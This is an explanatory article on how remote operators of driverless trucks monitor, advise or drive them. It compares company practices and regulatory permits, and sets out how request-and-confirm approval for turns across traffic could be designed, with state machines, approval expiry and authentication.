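# Remote operators of driverless trucks: when a human should confirm a manoeuvre, and how the decision points are designed

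## What do remote operators of driverless trucks do?

A remote operator of a driverless truck monitors, advises or drives it from outside the vehicle. Operators typically watch live video from the truck's cameras in a control room, which may be a few streets or several hundred kilometres from the road. Truck companies employ them because the software does some of a driver's jobs badly or not at all, such as making sense of an unusual road closure or talking to a police officer who has stopped the truck.

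Driverless trucks are still few. The developer Aurora Innovation planned to go from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The Swedish company Einride has two trucks without cabs in daily service in Ohio and one in Germany. Bot Auto, of Houston, has hauled a commercial load to the Dallas area with nobody on board, and Kodiak Robotics is preparing to do the same for IKEA. Each of these companies gives its remote staff a different job.

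How much say remote operators should have is an open design question, and it is most pressing for manoeuvres that a truck cannot easily undo. The usual example is a turn across oncoming traffic. Halfway through, a long trailer blocks the opposing lanes, and stopping there may be worse than going on. An engineer could therefore use a request-and-confirm arrangement, in which the truck proposes the turn and carries it out only after a remote operator approves.

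### What the truck does by itself

The engineering body SAE sorts automated vehicles into six levels, from zero (no driving automation) to five (full automation). The driverless trucks now on public roads are Level 4, which means they drive themselves within set conditions and do not depend on a person taking over to stay safe. A Level 3 vehicle needs someone ready to take the wheel when the system hands back control. A truck with no cab has no steering wheel, so the vehicle itself must respond safely to a failure.

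The system performs the dynamic driving task, which consists of moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating, along with watching the road and responding to what appears on it. SAE includes planning manoeuvres, such as lane changes and turns, in this task, but excludes choosing the destination and route. Much of what companies claim about their remote staff depends on this definition. When a company states that its operators take no part in the dynamic driving task, it is telling the public that nobody outside the truck steers or brakes. But an operator who approves a turn has a say in a decision that is part of the task, even without steering or braking.

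Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. In its safety self-assessment, the truck developer Torc Robotics (2024) says it will define and document this domain, and document how it tests and validates the system's behaviour inside it. Domains vary widely in size. Bot Auto's Texas run covered 230 miles of motorway and side streets, while Einride's route in Germany is about 400 metres long.

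When the truck leaves its domain, or something breaks, it should bring itself to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. *Remote Operation in a Modern Context* (Lindgren and Larsson Vahlberg, 2023) explains that for TuSimple, an American truck developer, this could mean pulling into an emergency lane, coming to a complete stop and then calling for assistance. Bot Auto's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which he described to Fox News as slowing down, creating space and coming to a controlled safe state. He said the truck sometimes stops at once and sometimes continues briefly to reach a safer place. Being able to continue matters a good deal at a junction, because the nearest place to stop can be the worst one.

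### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote operators can have three levels of involvement. Remote monitoring means watching the vehicle's state and video without influencing its driving. Remote assistance means giving the vehicle information, advice or approval while its own system keeps doing the driving. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle from a distance.

A remote driver steers the truck directly, using a steering wheel in the control room. A remote assistant instead sends suggestions, such as a way round an obstacle, to the driving software, which works out how to follow them and can reject them. Remote driving therefore needs a connection good enough to drive by, while remote assistance can work over a worse one, provided that the truck is safe while it waits.

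A master's thesis by Lindgren and Larsson Vahlberg, written at Chalmers University of Technology in association with Einride, describes the operator's equipment with two older terms from the robotics researchers Fong and Thorpe. With a direct control interface, the operator acts as the driver. This needs high bandwidth and low latency, meaning little delay both between an event at the vehicle and its appearance to the operator and between the operator's input and the vehicle's response. With a supervisory control interface, the operator breaks a job into smaller goals, which the vehicle achieves on its own. These abstract commands tolerate more delay.

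A 2021 design by Kettwich and colleagues is an example of supervisory remote operation, though it is for driverless shuttles in German public transport, not trucks. The operator sets waypoints on a touchscreen and the shuttle drives to them. According to the thesis, if the shuttle can no longer calculate a path between the waypoints, the designers would have somebody drive it directly.

Ordering a stop fits none of the three definitions well. An operator who can halt the truck does more than monitor it, because stopping it influences its driving, but the operator neither advises the truck nor steers it. Operators commonly have this power. TuSimple built a monitoring system that could put any of its vehicles into a minimal risk condition, and the remote supervisors of Einride's truck in Germany can switch off its driving function. Companies often describe people with this power as monitors,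 so readers can't tell from that word alone what an operator can do to a moving truck.

### From Starsky's remote driver to Kodiak's rig

The first remote operators of driverless trucks drove them from a distance. In 2019, according to Axios, the start-up Starsky Robotics sent a truck with nobody inside along a Florida highway. The truck drove through a rest area near Orlando, merged onto the highway from the left, held 55 miles per hour, changed lanes and exited on the right through a toll booth. The remote driver sat in an office in Jacksonville, two hours away, with three computer screens, a steering wheel, pedals and buttons. He steered the truck onto the highway and off it again. In between, he set the speed and the automation took over, and he intervened only to order the lane change.

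Starsky's co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher said a human drove 0.2 miles, or 2% of the journey, which implies a trip of about ten miles. The figure is his own, and measuring by distance understates the human's role, because those 0.2 miles included the manoeuvring at either end of the highway, where one would expect the driving to be hardest.

In the early history of driverless trucks, Starsky's lane change comes closest to a human decision about a single manoeuvre. A person decided that the truck should change lanes, and the software did the steering. This was a command and not request-and-confirm, because the person initiated the lane change instead of approving a proposal from the truck. There are also two reasons not to read too much into the run. Chase vehicles followed Starsky's trucks so that a driver could climb into the cab if a truck stopped on the highway, and the company depended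 on ordinary cellular networks, whose occasional glitches could delay a remote decision.

Kodiak has adopted remote-driving equipment from Vay, a Berlin start-up that built it for car-sharing. Vay's staff remotely drive an empty car to a customer, who then drives it in the ordinary way, and a remote driver collects it afterwards. The operator's rig has a steering wheel, a screen, vehicle controls and low-latency communication software. According to EVMagz, trained staff use it to guide a Kodiak truck at low speed through places such as construction zones or areas with traffic enforcement.

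With the steering wheel, the remote driver "tells the vehicle where to go" while Kodiak's own system keeps running all its checks, according to Kodiak's chief technology officer, Andreas Wendel. Kodiak calls this "assisted autonomy". The companies themselves speak of remote driving, but by the definitions above it is closer to assistance, because the software retains overall command. The equipment in the control room is therefore a poor guide to the operator's role.

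Kodiak began looking into remote driving after it won a US Army contract in 2022, because army vehicles meet many situations in which, as Wendel put it, they cannot just rely on the automation. Teaching the system to understand those situations is "very tricky", he said, and having a person point the way is easier. Kodiak has yet to prove the arrangement for ordinary freight. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*, from October 2026, quotes Kodiak as "only months away" from hauling for IKEA without a human in the cab. Kodiak had delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years, all with a safety observer aboard.

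### Aurora's specialists, who advise and cannot drive

Aurora has given the fullest public account of remote assistance for trucks, in reply to questions about its remote staff that US senator Edward Markey sent on 3 February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written two weeks later by senior vice president Gerardo Interiano, describes specialists who answer requests that a truck sends in certain scenarios. At an unusual road closure, for example, the specialist supplies human context that the truck lacks. Interiano compares the job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver today.

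The specialists cannot drive the truck, because Aurora built its system so that nobody can operate the steering, brakes or accelerator from outside. Interiano also describes this as protection against hackers. Nor can the specialists force the truck to follow a suggestion. The software acts on one "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely", and rejects any that it assesses as unsafe. Aurora is following a best practice announced in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group to which it belongs. Under that guidance, a remote assistant may provide information or advice, but the automated system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

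Aurora requires that the truck be no less safe if a remote operator doesn't answer, whatever the reason. The truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. The letter contains no test results showing how well the trucks meet this design requirement.

The letter describes what Aurora's specialists are allowed to do but gives little detail and almost no numbers about their daily work. Markey asked how often trucks call for assistance and what share of the sessions changes the vehicle's plan, and Interiano answered that the frequency varies. When Markey asked for average and worst-case delays, Interiano did not answer the question and said instead that the truck operates safely without its specialists. He withheld further operational details as commercially sensitive and offered to brief the senator in private.

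He said Aurora's remote operators work 12-hour day or night shifts in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. They need an ordinary US driving licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record, though some are former truck drivers whom Aurora has retrained. Kodiak requires commercial driving licences from all its operators, who guide the truck with a steering wheel. The difference is reasonable if the companies describe the roles accurately, because handling a truck's path requires knowing how a loaded trailer behaves, and explaining a road closure may not.

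Aurora's trucks make ordinary manoeuvres on their own. Financial Express reported that The Wall Street Journal saw one truck let cars merge and another change lanes to give more room to a truck on the shoulder. Aurora's specialists act only when a truck requests support in certain scenarios, so they presumably play no part in a routine lane change. In 2019, Starsky used a remote operator in Jacksonville for routine lane changes.

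### Einride's operators, who watch and can step in

Einride builds trucks without cabs, and its remote operators watch them more continuously than Aurora's operators watch theirs. Einride (2026) states in its 6 October 2026 announcement of the Ohio service that a remote operator monitors each truck from off the site and can step in if needed. Einride's *The SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a March 2026 essay on federal legislation, describes its operators as licensed professionals who actively observe the vehicles. In the United States they hold commercial driving licences. They watch the truck's behaviour and the health of its systems, and "step in when defined scenarios require human judgment".

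Einride's essay does not define that last phrase. The defined scenarios could include turns across traffic, or they may be only breakdowns and blocked roads. "Step in" could mean giving advice, ordering the truck to stop or driving it remotely.

Older evidence shows that Einride's equipment has allowed people to drive its trucks remotely. Einride's *Outside the box* (2021) says visitors to a motoring festival in England operated one of its trucks on the AstaZero test track in Sweden, 1,200 kilometres away. In 2023, Lindgren and Larsson Vahlberg described the company's operator station as three screens, a lever, a dial and a panel of buttons. They designed their own prototype for direct control, with one operator per truck. At that time, Einride required its remote operators to hold a heavy truck licence and to have driven conventional trucks, although Swedish trial rules did not require a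 particular licence.

None of this proves that the operators in Ohio can drive the trucks there in 2026. The commercial licence is only weak evidence that they can, because a company could also want experienced truckers just to watch. Einride's March 2026 announcement of a safety self-assessment lists minimal risk manoeuvres and automatic transitions to a safe state when the system or its surroundings reach a limit. By this account, the truck can stop without the operator, so the operator must be there to notice problems the truck has not detected or to get it going again.

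### Bot Auto and the first minute

Bot Auto presents itself as a company that doesn't need remote operators. Its truck left a truck park in northeast Houston late at night and drove 230 miles up Interstate 45 to deliver a paying customer's load in Hutchins, just south of Dallas. According to Hou, whose account Fox News reported, the run had no safety driver, observer or remote operator.

By Hou's definition, a "fully humanless" truck must stay safe for the first minute of any problem even if nobody notices the problem, makes a decision or responds. He ruled out a safety driver, a person monitoring from the back seat and a "low-latency remote human fallback", meaning a person on a fast connection who has to save the truck when it fails. He said Bot Auto may still have "operational visibility", meaning that people can watch the truck, and compared this to an airport tower that can monitor an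 aircraft but does not fly it.

The company employs remote assistants who, by its own description, monitor operations from a mission control, confirm a vehicle's status, supply information about cargo and routes, and talk to the police and emergency services. They can also switch on the hazard lights remotely or help shut the vehicle down when an officer directs it. So "humanless" describes the driving and its safety, while people still work in the rest of the business.

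At 60 miles per hour a truck covers a mile in one minute, so Hou's standard leaves the response to any emergency at speed entirely to the machine. The standard still allows a truck to wait for human approval where waiting is safe. For example, a truck could stay at a stop line until a remote operator approves its turn. No human has to act within a minute to keep that truck safe, and a slow answer only delays it and perhaps the drivers behind. Aurora's requirement about unanswered requests follows the same logic. Both companies have made commitments about what happens when the operator doesn't respond, but either commitment can be met whether the truck asks often, seldom or never.

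### What permits and regulators show

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the companies, in press releases, interviews and one letter to a senator who was investigating them. Permits are better evidence, because an authority that doubts a company's claim can set permit conditions that reflect that doubt.

On 15 September 2026, Einride and the supermarket chain Lidl announced the first cabless Level 4 truck in daily operation on a German public road, in Edermünde, near Kassel. The truck operates under a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). Einride says the permit reflects an extensive safety validation, which confirmed that the technology can operate "reliably and safely under real-world conditions on public roads".

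The trial conditions are cautious. Jendrischik (2026), in *Fahrerloser Lkw*, reports that the KBA issued a trial permit on 14 August 2026 and that it expires on 28 February 2027. The truck carries up to 15 pallets between a Lidl distribution centre and a shop about 400 metres away, up to three times a day. It may not exceed 25 km/h, and at that speed the trip takes about a minute. Kellerhoff (2026), in *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw*, adds that the truck runs at night.

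The KBA also requires an escort vehicle, with a driver, to follow the truck, which Lidl and Einride do not mention in their announcement. In the first phase of the project, a worker from the escort vehicle also loads and unloads the truck. German law requires technical supervision, a remote role whose staff watch the operation and can switch off the automated driving function. Jendrischik notes that Einride does not disclose how many people do this work. Each one-minute trip therefore involves one person in the escort vehicle and at least one more supervising remotely.

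The permit is still significant because a strict authority, the KBA, approved an Einride vehicle that nobody could drive from on board. Earlier German permits for Level 4 went almost entirely to buses, shuttles and cars, nearly always with a safety driver at the wheel, and even the trucks in a motorway research project by MAN had a driver's seat. For now, though, the KBA's approval covers only 400 metres at 25 km/h, with a car following the vehicle.

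Evidence about the Ohio service is thinner. The two trucks carry freight on scheduled routes between EASE Logistics warehouses in Marysville, partly on company land and partly on local public roads. Daily operation began in September 2026. Guthrie's (2026) trade-press article *Einride and EASE Logistics now live with driverless EVs moving freight daily* and OKDiario's *Dos camiones eléctricos sin conductor ni cabina ya mueven mercancías*, published in Spain, both report the launch and follow the companies' announcement. OKDiario also draws on the May 2026 announcement, according to which the service is a proof of concept and the trucks handle everything from routine driving to unforeseen situations themselves. If so, it is unclear what the operators step in for.

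The deployment is part of the Ohio and Indiana state transport departments' $8.8 million project on truck automation, which began in 2021. This means the deployment has public sponsorship, but that is not a published finding about what the remote operator can do.

IoT World Today's *NHTSA gives Einride approval to operate its Autonomous Electric Transport trucks* (2022) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had approved a pilot in which a "Remote Pod Operator" would monitor a truck without a windshield or mirrors. Einride's *Latest news* announced a fifth such approval in March 2026. A remote human has thus served as a monitor since the first American pilot.

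American rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway shoulder to set out warning triangles within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has no driver to do this. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024, saying the proposal lacked the monitoring controls needed for highway safety. In the newest federal decision, effective 7 October 2026, it reversed course and allowed Level 4 trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead for five years, as Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reports.

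The exemption that lets driverless trucks use beacons instead of warning triangles requires operation within the validated design domain, crash reports and an annual report, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected that a beacon may be useless when the truck lies on its side or the lights fail. The agency conceded that such cases exist, but answered that triangles also get knocked over, or drivers never take them out of the cab. The exemption makes it easier to comply with federal law when a truck reaches a minimal risk condition on a highway shoulder, but it does not address who approves a manoeuvre.

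Texas, where Bot Auto and Aurora operate, has had an authorisation programme for commercial driverless vehicles since it passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025. Hou told Fox News that Bot Auto had applied and met every requirement, including the ability to stop safely if something fails. The state's approval is a check on the company, but Bot Auto set the one-minute standard itself and used its own validation framework to decide that the truck was ready.

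Einride had to submit an independent review before the Swedish Transport Agency would approve trials of its trucks on public roads in 2025. The research institute RISE carried out the review, which covered cyber security and the functional safety of the control system, including its ability to detect obstacles. Einride's *Independently assessing the safety case for our autonomous trucks* reports that the review found "satisfactory safety" for the intended design and operational design domain.

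RISE's review is stronger evidence than Einride's own word, with some reservations. RISE has reviewed Einride's designs since 2019, does joint research with the company, and owns the AstaZero track where Einride has shown its truck. Einride has also based four national licensing processes on the same review. Neither obstacle detection nor cyber security bears on how well a remote operator judges traffic on a screen.

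### No truck company on record as requiring approval of turns

As of October 2026, no truck company is publicly known to require a remote operator's approval before its trucks turn across traffic or enter a crossing. Most available accounts suggest that companies don't require it. Bot Auto's route to Hutchins had stop lights, side streets and frontage roads, and Hou says no remote operator took part. Aurora's specialists respond to unusual situations. Of these accounts, only Einride's "defined scenarios" could include such a rule. Neither Einride nor Aurora publishes its detailed policies, though, so a company may have such a rule privately.

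There is a documented case among passenger vehicles. In a letter of 3 March 2026 replying to the same senator, May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for public transport and ride services, said its remote agents can suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes when a choice may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The agents cannot drive the vehicle, and the software must validate whatever they approve. It can reject, adjust or delay an approved choice if road conditions have changed.

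This is request-and-confirm with a further check after the human's answer. May Mobility decides in advance which behaviour needs no approval and brings in a person only for the rest, which limits the number of requests. It is unclear from the letter whether an ordinary left turn needs approval.

"Decision points" is a working term here for places on a truck's route, or conditions it meets on the way, where it must have the operator's answer before it goes on. What the answer does depends on what the truck would have done without it. If the truck would have made the turn by itself, the operator is checking a plan and has to catch any mistake the software has missed. If the truck would have stayed where it was, for instance in front of a closed lane, the operator is releasing it from a stop and has to get it moving without creating a danger. Aurora's road closure looks like the second case.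 A rule that every unprotected turn needs approval would be an example of the first, and would be harder for the operator, who would have to look for faults in a plan the truck was ready to carry out.

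## How does a truck ask for confirmation and act on the answer?

A truck that needs approval for a turn sends its proposed manoeuvre to a remote operator, waits in a safe place for the answer, and checks the answer against what its sensors show before it moves. Truck companies have published almost nothing about this exchange. Most public information comes from robotaxi companies and university research on cars and shuttles, and an engineer would have to adapt it to a vehicle with a long trailer.

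### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a truck has to turn left in a country where people drive on the right. The light is green, but there is no green arrow, so oncoming vehicles have priority. *Remote Assistance for Autonomous Vehicles in Predetermined Situations* (Fairfield, Herbach and Furman, 2021) describes how a vehicle could ask for help with this turn. It is a patent application for the robotaxi company Waymo, from a family of applications that began in 2014. It is evidence that Waymo's engineers worked the idea out, but not that Waymo ever used it.

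The truck can use its route to estimate when it will reach a turn at a junction, and notify the control room well in advance so that an operator has time to become free. Fairfield and colleagues suggest keeping some operators available at all times for situations that come without warning, such as a temporary stop sign.

The truck slows down as it approaches the junction and stops if it has no answer yet. It should stop at the line, not in the middle of the junction, where human drivers often wait for a gap. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), the planning software keeps sending the controller a "standstill trajectory" until the operator confirms, so the vehicle stays where it is if the answer gets lost.

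The request contains the proposed manoeuvre, live video, and the lanes and road users the truck's software has detected. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) shows staff working with camera feeds, which they can rewind, and a 3D model of what the car detects. With both, an operator can notice a motorcycle that appears in the video but is missing from the model. Fairfield and colleagues also propose displaying how old the picture is.

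The operator can approve the manoeuvre, reject it or offer another option. In its reply to Senator Markey, Motional, another robotaxi developer, described a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops and sends a proposed plan to an agent. The agent may approve the plan or suggest an alternative, such as two successive lane changes to get round the blockage. A truck operator might reject the left turn and send the truck on to a junction with a green arrow.

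The software must be able to interpret whatever the operator sends. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) calls for a formal way of expressing guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it without ambiguity. Fairfield and colleagues address this by having the vehicle ask only in situations it can detect, and only when it can ask a useful question and interpret the answer automatically.

Finally, the truck checks the answer against the current scene. Motional's software checks the surroundings again when it is about to carry out the manoeuvre and does not proceed if it detects, for example, an object in the planned path. After the operator approves a turn, the truck may therefore move, wait or abandon the turn. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning*, the operator monitors the vehicle throughout and ends the session only after checking that the problem is solved.

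### The exchange as a state machine

Engineers usually write such an exchange as a state machine, which lists the states the truck can be in and the events that move it from one to another. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) published one for a whole day's service. They designed it for passenger vehicles but say it can be adapted to logistics.

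Wolf and colleagues first recorded the tasks of safety drivers in today's automated vehicles to find out what remote operators would have to do. Safety drivers give the vehicle permission to enter junctions and pass crosswalks. Wolf and colleagues expected Level 4 vehicles to decide this themselves, with remote operators helping only in exceptional cases. Requiring approval for every unprotected turn would give remote operators part of the safety driver's job.

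A state machine for a single approved turn can be much smaller. This is a generic design, not any company's.

| State | What the truck does | Normal way out | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Sends the request and slows down | Approval: Ready. Rejection: Abandoning | At the last comfortable braking point: Holding |
| Holding | Stands at the stop line and keeps the request up to date | Approval: Ready. Rejection: Abandoning | Tries a second operator once, then Abandoning |
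| Ready | Has a valid approval and looks for a gap | Path clear: Turning | Approval expires: Holding, with a new request |
| Turning | Makes the turn under its own control | Trailer clear of the junction: exchange over | Blocked halfway: alerts the operator and clears the junction as soon as it safely can |
| Abandoning | Looks for a route that needs no approval | Route found: drives on | No route: Stopped |
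| Stopped | Stays in a minimal risk condition and calls for help | Operator or crew releases it | Control room sends a crew |

No timeout leads to the turn, so the truck never treats silence as approval. The design also needs a limit on how often the truck may ask. Otherwise the truck could alternate between Holding and Ready for the whole rush hour as one approval after another expired.

Abandoning a manoeuvre is harder than it looks in the table. A truck at the front of a left-turn lane may have no legal way to go straight on, and it can't easily reverse with cars behind it. The decision point should therefore be far enough back that the truck still has another route if the answer is no, even if it later has to wait at the line for a gap before turning.

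Long waits can also hold up other traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco that darkened traffic signals, Waymo counted 1,593 occasions when one of its cars stood for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo acknowledged in a filing with California's regulator that its stationary cars added to the congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so sending a crew as soon as the first timeout expires would usually be unnecessary, though there is more reason to hurry when a truck is blocking a junction.

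### "Go now" and "you may go when clear"

An operator's approval can mean "go now" or "you may go when clear". In the first case, the operator watches the oncoming traffic and decides when the truck should turn. In the second, the operator approves the turn but leaves the timing to the truck.

With "go now", every delay uses up part of the time gap, meaning the seconds until the next oncoming vehicle arrives. Let $G$ be the gap when the camera recorded the picture, $D$ the total delay before the truck starts to move, and $C$ the time the truck needs to clear the oncoming lanes. The delay includes sending the video, the operator's decision, sending the answer and the truck's own reaction. The turn is safe only if

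$$G > D + C.$$

Suppose the gap is 12 seconds and the truck needs 9. A delay of 2 seconds leaves a margin of 1 second, so if the operator takes 2 seconds longer to decide, the gap is too short.

"Go when clear" avoids most of this, because the truck measures the gap with its own sensors and only its reaction time matters. The operator judges things that change slowly: whether the road beyond the junction is open, whether the whole trailer will fit on the far side, and whether a police officer is directing traffic. An answer about these can still be correct several seconds later.

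However, under "go when clear" nobody checks the truck's judgement of the oncoming traffic, so this doesn't solve the problem if an engineer added the confirmation because the software sometimes misses approaching vehicles. The patent application has the operator verify on live video that nothing is coming, which is closer to "go now". Motional's account is closer to "go when clear", since its car re-evaluates the scene when it executes the manoeuvre.

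An engineer can also require both, so that the truck moves only when the operator says go and its own sensors show that the gap is clear. This catches more mistakes, such as when the truck misses a vehicle that the operator can see. It also makes the truck miss usable gaps, because a gap may be too short by the time both conditions are met. Choosing "go now" doesn't remove the delay, so the truck must still subtract it from the gap.

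### What has to come with an approval

An approval needs an expiry time because it is based on the scene at one moment. The truck should measure that time from when it recorded the image the operator judged, not from when the answer arrived, because a slow connection can make an old answer look new. If the truck uses its own clock for this, that clock doesn't have to match the control room's. The time limit depends on the question: an approval to go now is no longer valid after a second or two, while an answer about a closed lane may stay valid for minutes.

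May Mobility told Markey that its system prevents the vehicle from executing expired or unauthorised commands. The company did not say how soon a command expires.

Each approval should also be valid for only one manoeuvre. The truck can ensure this by numbering each request and accepting an answer only if its number, junction and path match the request. Otherwise, a truck that gets a late yes after driving past its turn might apply it to the next junction. If an operator is dealing with two trucks, one might also act on an answer meant for the other. The truck must invalidate each approval as soon as it uses it, or somebody who had recorded the message could send it again.

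Authentication establishes who sent the answer. May Mobility uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each end proves its identity with a digital certificate. Its staff also need more than a password to log in. Waymo writes in its own letter that each agent's account gives access only to the functions for which that agent is certified, which adds a check on competence. For trucks, this could mean that only operators trained in long-vehicle turns can approve those turns.

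Even if a company rules out remote steering and braking, as Aurora does, a forged approval could still start a turn that the truck would otherwise have waited to make. Only the truck's final check could then prevent the turn.

The log should record the request, what the operator saw, the answer, the time of each step and what the truck then did. Investigators need all of it to tell a wrong answer from a right answer that arrived late. May Mobility records its agents' proposals in the vehicle log and also records their screens. According to Interiano, Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool and links the recording to that person's identity. This recording doesn't cover the time the truck waited before anyone opened the request, so the truck needs to log that itself.

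### Request-and-confirm among the ways of helping a vehicle

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the research literature, which is mostly about passenger vehicles, into six concepts according to how much of the driving software the human replaces. The first three concepts in the table are remote driving and the other three are remote assistance.

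| Concept | What the operator does | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Carries out the commands |
| Shared control | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Overrides commands that would lead to a collision |
| Trajectory guidance | Supplies a path with speeds | Follows it |
| Waypoint guidance | Marks points on a map or camera image | Plans its own way along them |
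| Interactive path planning | Chooses among paths the vehicle suggests | Computes the paths and drives the chosen one |
| Perception modification | Tells the vehicle whether a detected object is a real obstacle | Plans and drives with the corrected picture |

Request-and-confirm is closest to interactive path planning, except that the vehicle may offer only one path. Wolf and colleagues call request-and-confirm "maneuver clearance" and use "maneuver proposal" for cases where the human makes the suggestion. German law requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to be able to propose manoeuvres for their technical supervision to approve.

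The survey's concept fits a turn across traffic imperfectly, because it concerns where to drive and the turn is mostly a question of when. A path is a line on the road, and it becomes a trajectory once speeds are added. An operator who approves a path is therefore telling the truck to "go when clear" and leaving the timing to it. If the operator must also confirm that the oncoming lane is empty, the job is closer to perception modification.

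According to Majstorović and colleagues, interactive path planning reduces the operator's workload but requires working perception, planning and path-following software. The same must be true of request-and-confirm. It can help when a truck's software has low confidence in a manoeuvre, but a truck whose sensors have failed cannot send a sound proposal or check the operator's answer.

### Collaborative path planning as an algorithm

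A follow-up paper shows how a vehicle can produce its own proposals. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, consider an automated vehicle that can't go on without leaving its operational design domain, for example because something blocks its lane. Their method works like this:

1. The vehicle stops driving automatically and contacts the control room.
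2. It adds the obstacle to its map and temporarily opens areas it normally may not use, such as bus lanes, parking areas and pavements. It may also consider crossing a solid line.
3. It searches the map for the cheapest routes past the obstacle, usually up to three, because more could overwhelm the operator.
4. It turns each route into a path that the vehicle can physically drive.
5. It sends the paths to the operator, labelled with the restrictions each would break, and highlights the cheapest.
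6. The operator picks one.
7. The vehicle checks whether the answer is valid. If so, it drives the path. If not, it reports an error and goes back to step 2.

The cost of going from road segment $i$ to segment $j$ is

$$c(i,j) = w_1\, d(i,j) + \frac{w_2}{p(i)},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance, $p(i)$ is how acceptable it is to drive on the segment, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each counts. Take invented values of $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 60$. A 50-metre detour through a bus lane with a preference of 6 costs $50 + 10 = 60$. A 35-metre detour over the pavement with a preference of 2 costs $35 + 30 = 65$. The vehicle therefore recommends the bus lane although it is longer, and the operator can still choose the pavement.

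The published formula can give a segment a lower penalty for breaking two restrictions than for breaking one. It adds up the preferences of the restrictions broken, and a higher total means a lower penalty. For example, a stretch of pavement with a preference of 2 has a penalty of 30. If it also requires crossing a solid line, with a preference of 1, the total rises to 3 and the penalty falls to 20. Adding up the penalties instead would fix this.

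The vehicle is responsible for driving and safety, and can bring itself to a minimal risk condition at any point. The operator monitors the vehicle and is responsible for the legality of leaving the domain.

Majstorović and Diermeyer tested the method only in simulation, in fairly simple scenes, and had not yet studied how operators cope with it. They give no limit on how long the vehicle waits for an answer or how long the answer stays valid. Their path planner uses curves designed for a car that can reverse, and reversing an articulated truck is a different problem. The method deals with release from a stop, so it would need changes to check a turn that the truck was ready to make.

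### Permission at May Mobility, advice at Waymo

May Mobility's staff approve choices that could take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the software can still hold back an approved choice. Taken literally, this makes the approval a permission, without which the vehicle must stay within its pre-approved behaviour.

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff advise the car by answering its specific requests for information, and that the software can use or reject their answers. In its letter to Markey, Waymo adds that a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed alone. Most of the time the software resolves the question before a person answers.

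Waymo and May Mobility both let the vehicle reject a human's approval, but they seem to differ on whether it must obey a refusal. If a Waymo car can reject any advice, it can presumably reject advice to wait, and it may go ahead before the operator answers. May Mobility lists ways its software can hold back an approved choice but doesn't mention going ahead with one that staff have refused. In a request-and-confirm system, the operator's refusal must be binding, especially when the operator is checking the truck's plan, because the operator is there to stop a truck that is ready to go.

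Advice and approval may differ less in practice than the terms suggest. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that the remote operator's role should be judged by whether their decision can harm road users, not by whether they have a remote steering wheel. By that test, advice that sets a stationary car moving deserves the same scrutiny as an approval.

### Whether the final check makes a wrong answer harmless

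Robotaxi companies often say the vehicle's final check protects against operators' mistakes. Zoox told Markey that even if an operator's information is out of date, its robotaxi won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The claim is plausible for things the vehicle can perceive. In its letter, Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

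The check can't do the same when the vehicle asks about a fact it couldn't establish alone. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, for example, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked remote assistance "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still extended, though there was no crash.

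The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is still working on the case. Its preliminary account doesn't cover the car's software's assessment of the bus or how the software checked the answer. If there was a check, it didn't stop the car from passing the bus.

The wording of the question added to the problem, because answering "No" let the car proceed. If the question had been "May I pass this bus?", "No" would have kept the car where it was. A truck's request should likewise name the manoeuvre, so that only a "Yes" can start it.

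Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that SAE gives classifying objects as an example of remote assistance, although recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, which the vehicle is supposed to perform itself. They found it unclear how to categorise systems in which a human supplies such information. The agent in Austin supplied it, and the car relied on the answer.

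The harm from a mistaken approval depends on the type of confirmation. If a truck is waiting because it can't interpret a police officer's gesture, a mistaken approval exposes it to danger it would otherwise have avoided. If the operator is checking a turn the truck would have made anyway, a mistaken approval adds no risk, unless the engineers have made the software less cautious because a human is checking. In that case, a careless approval can make the turn more dangerous than it would have been with no confirmation step.

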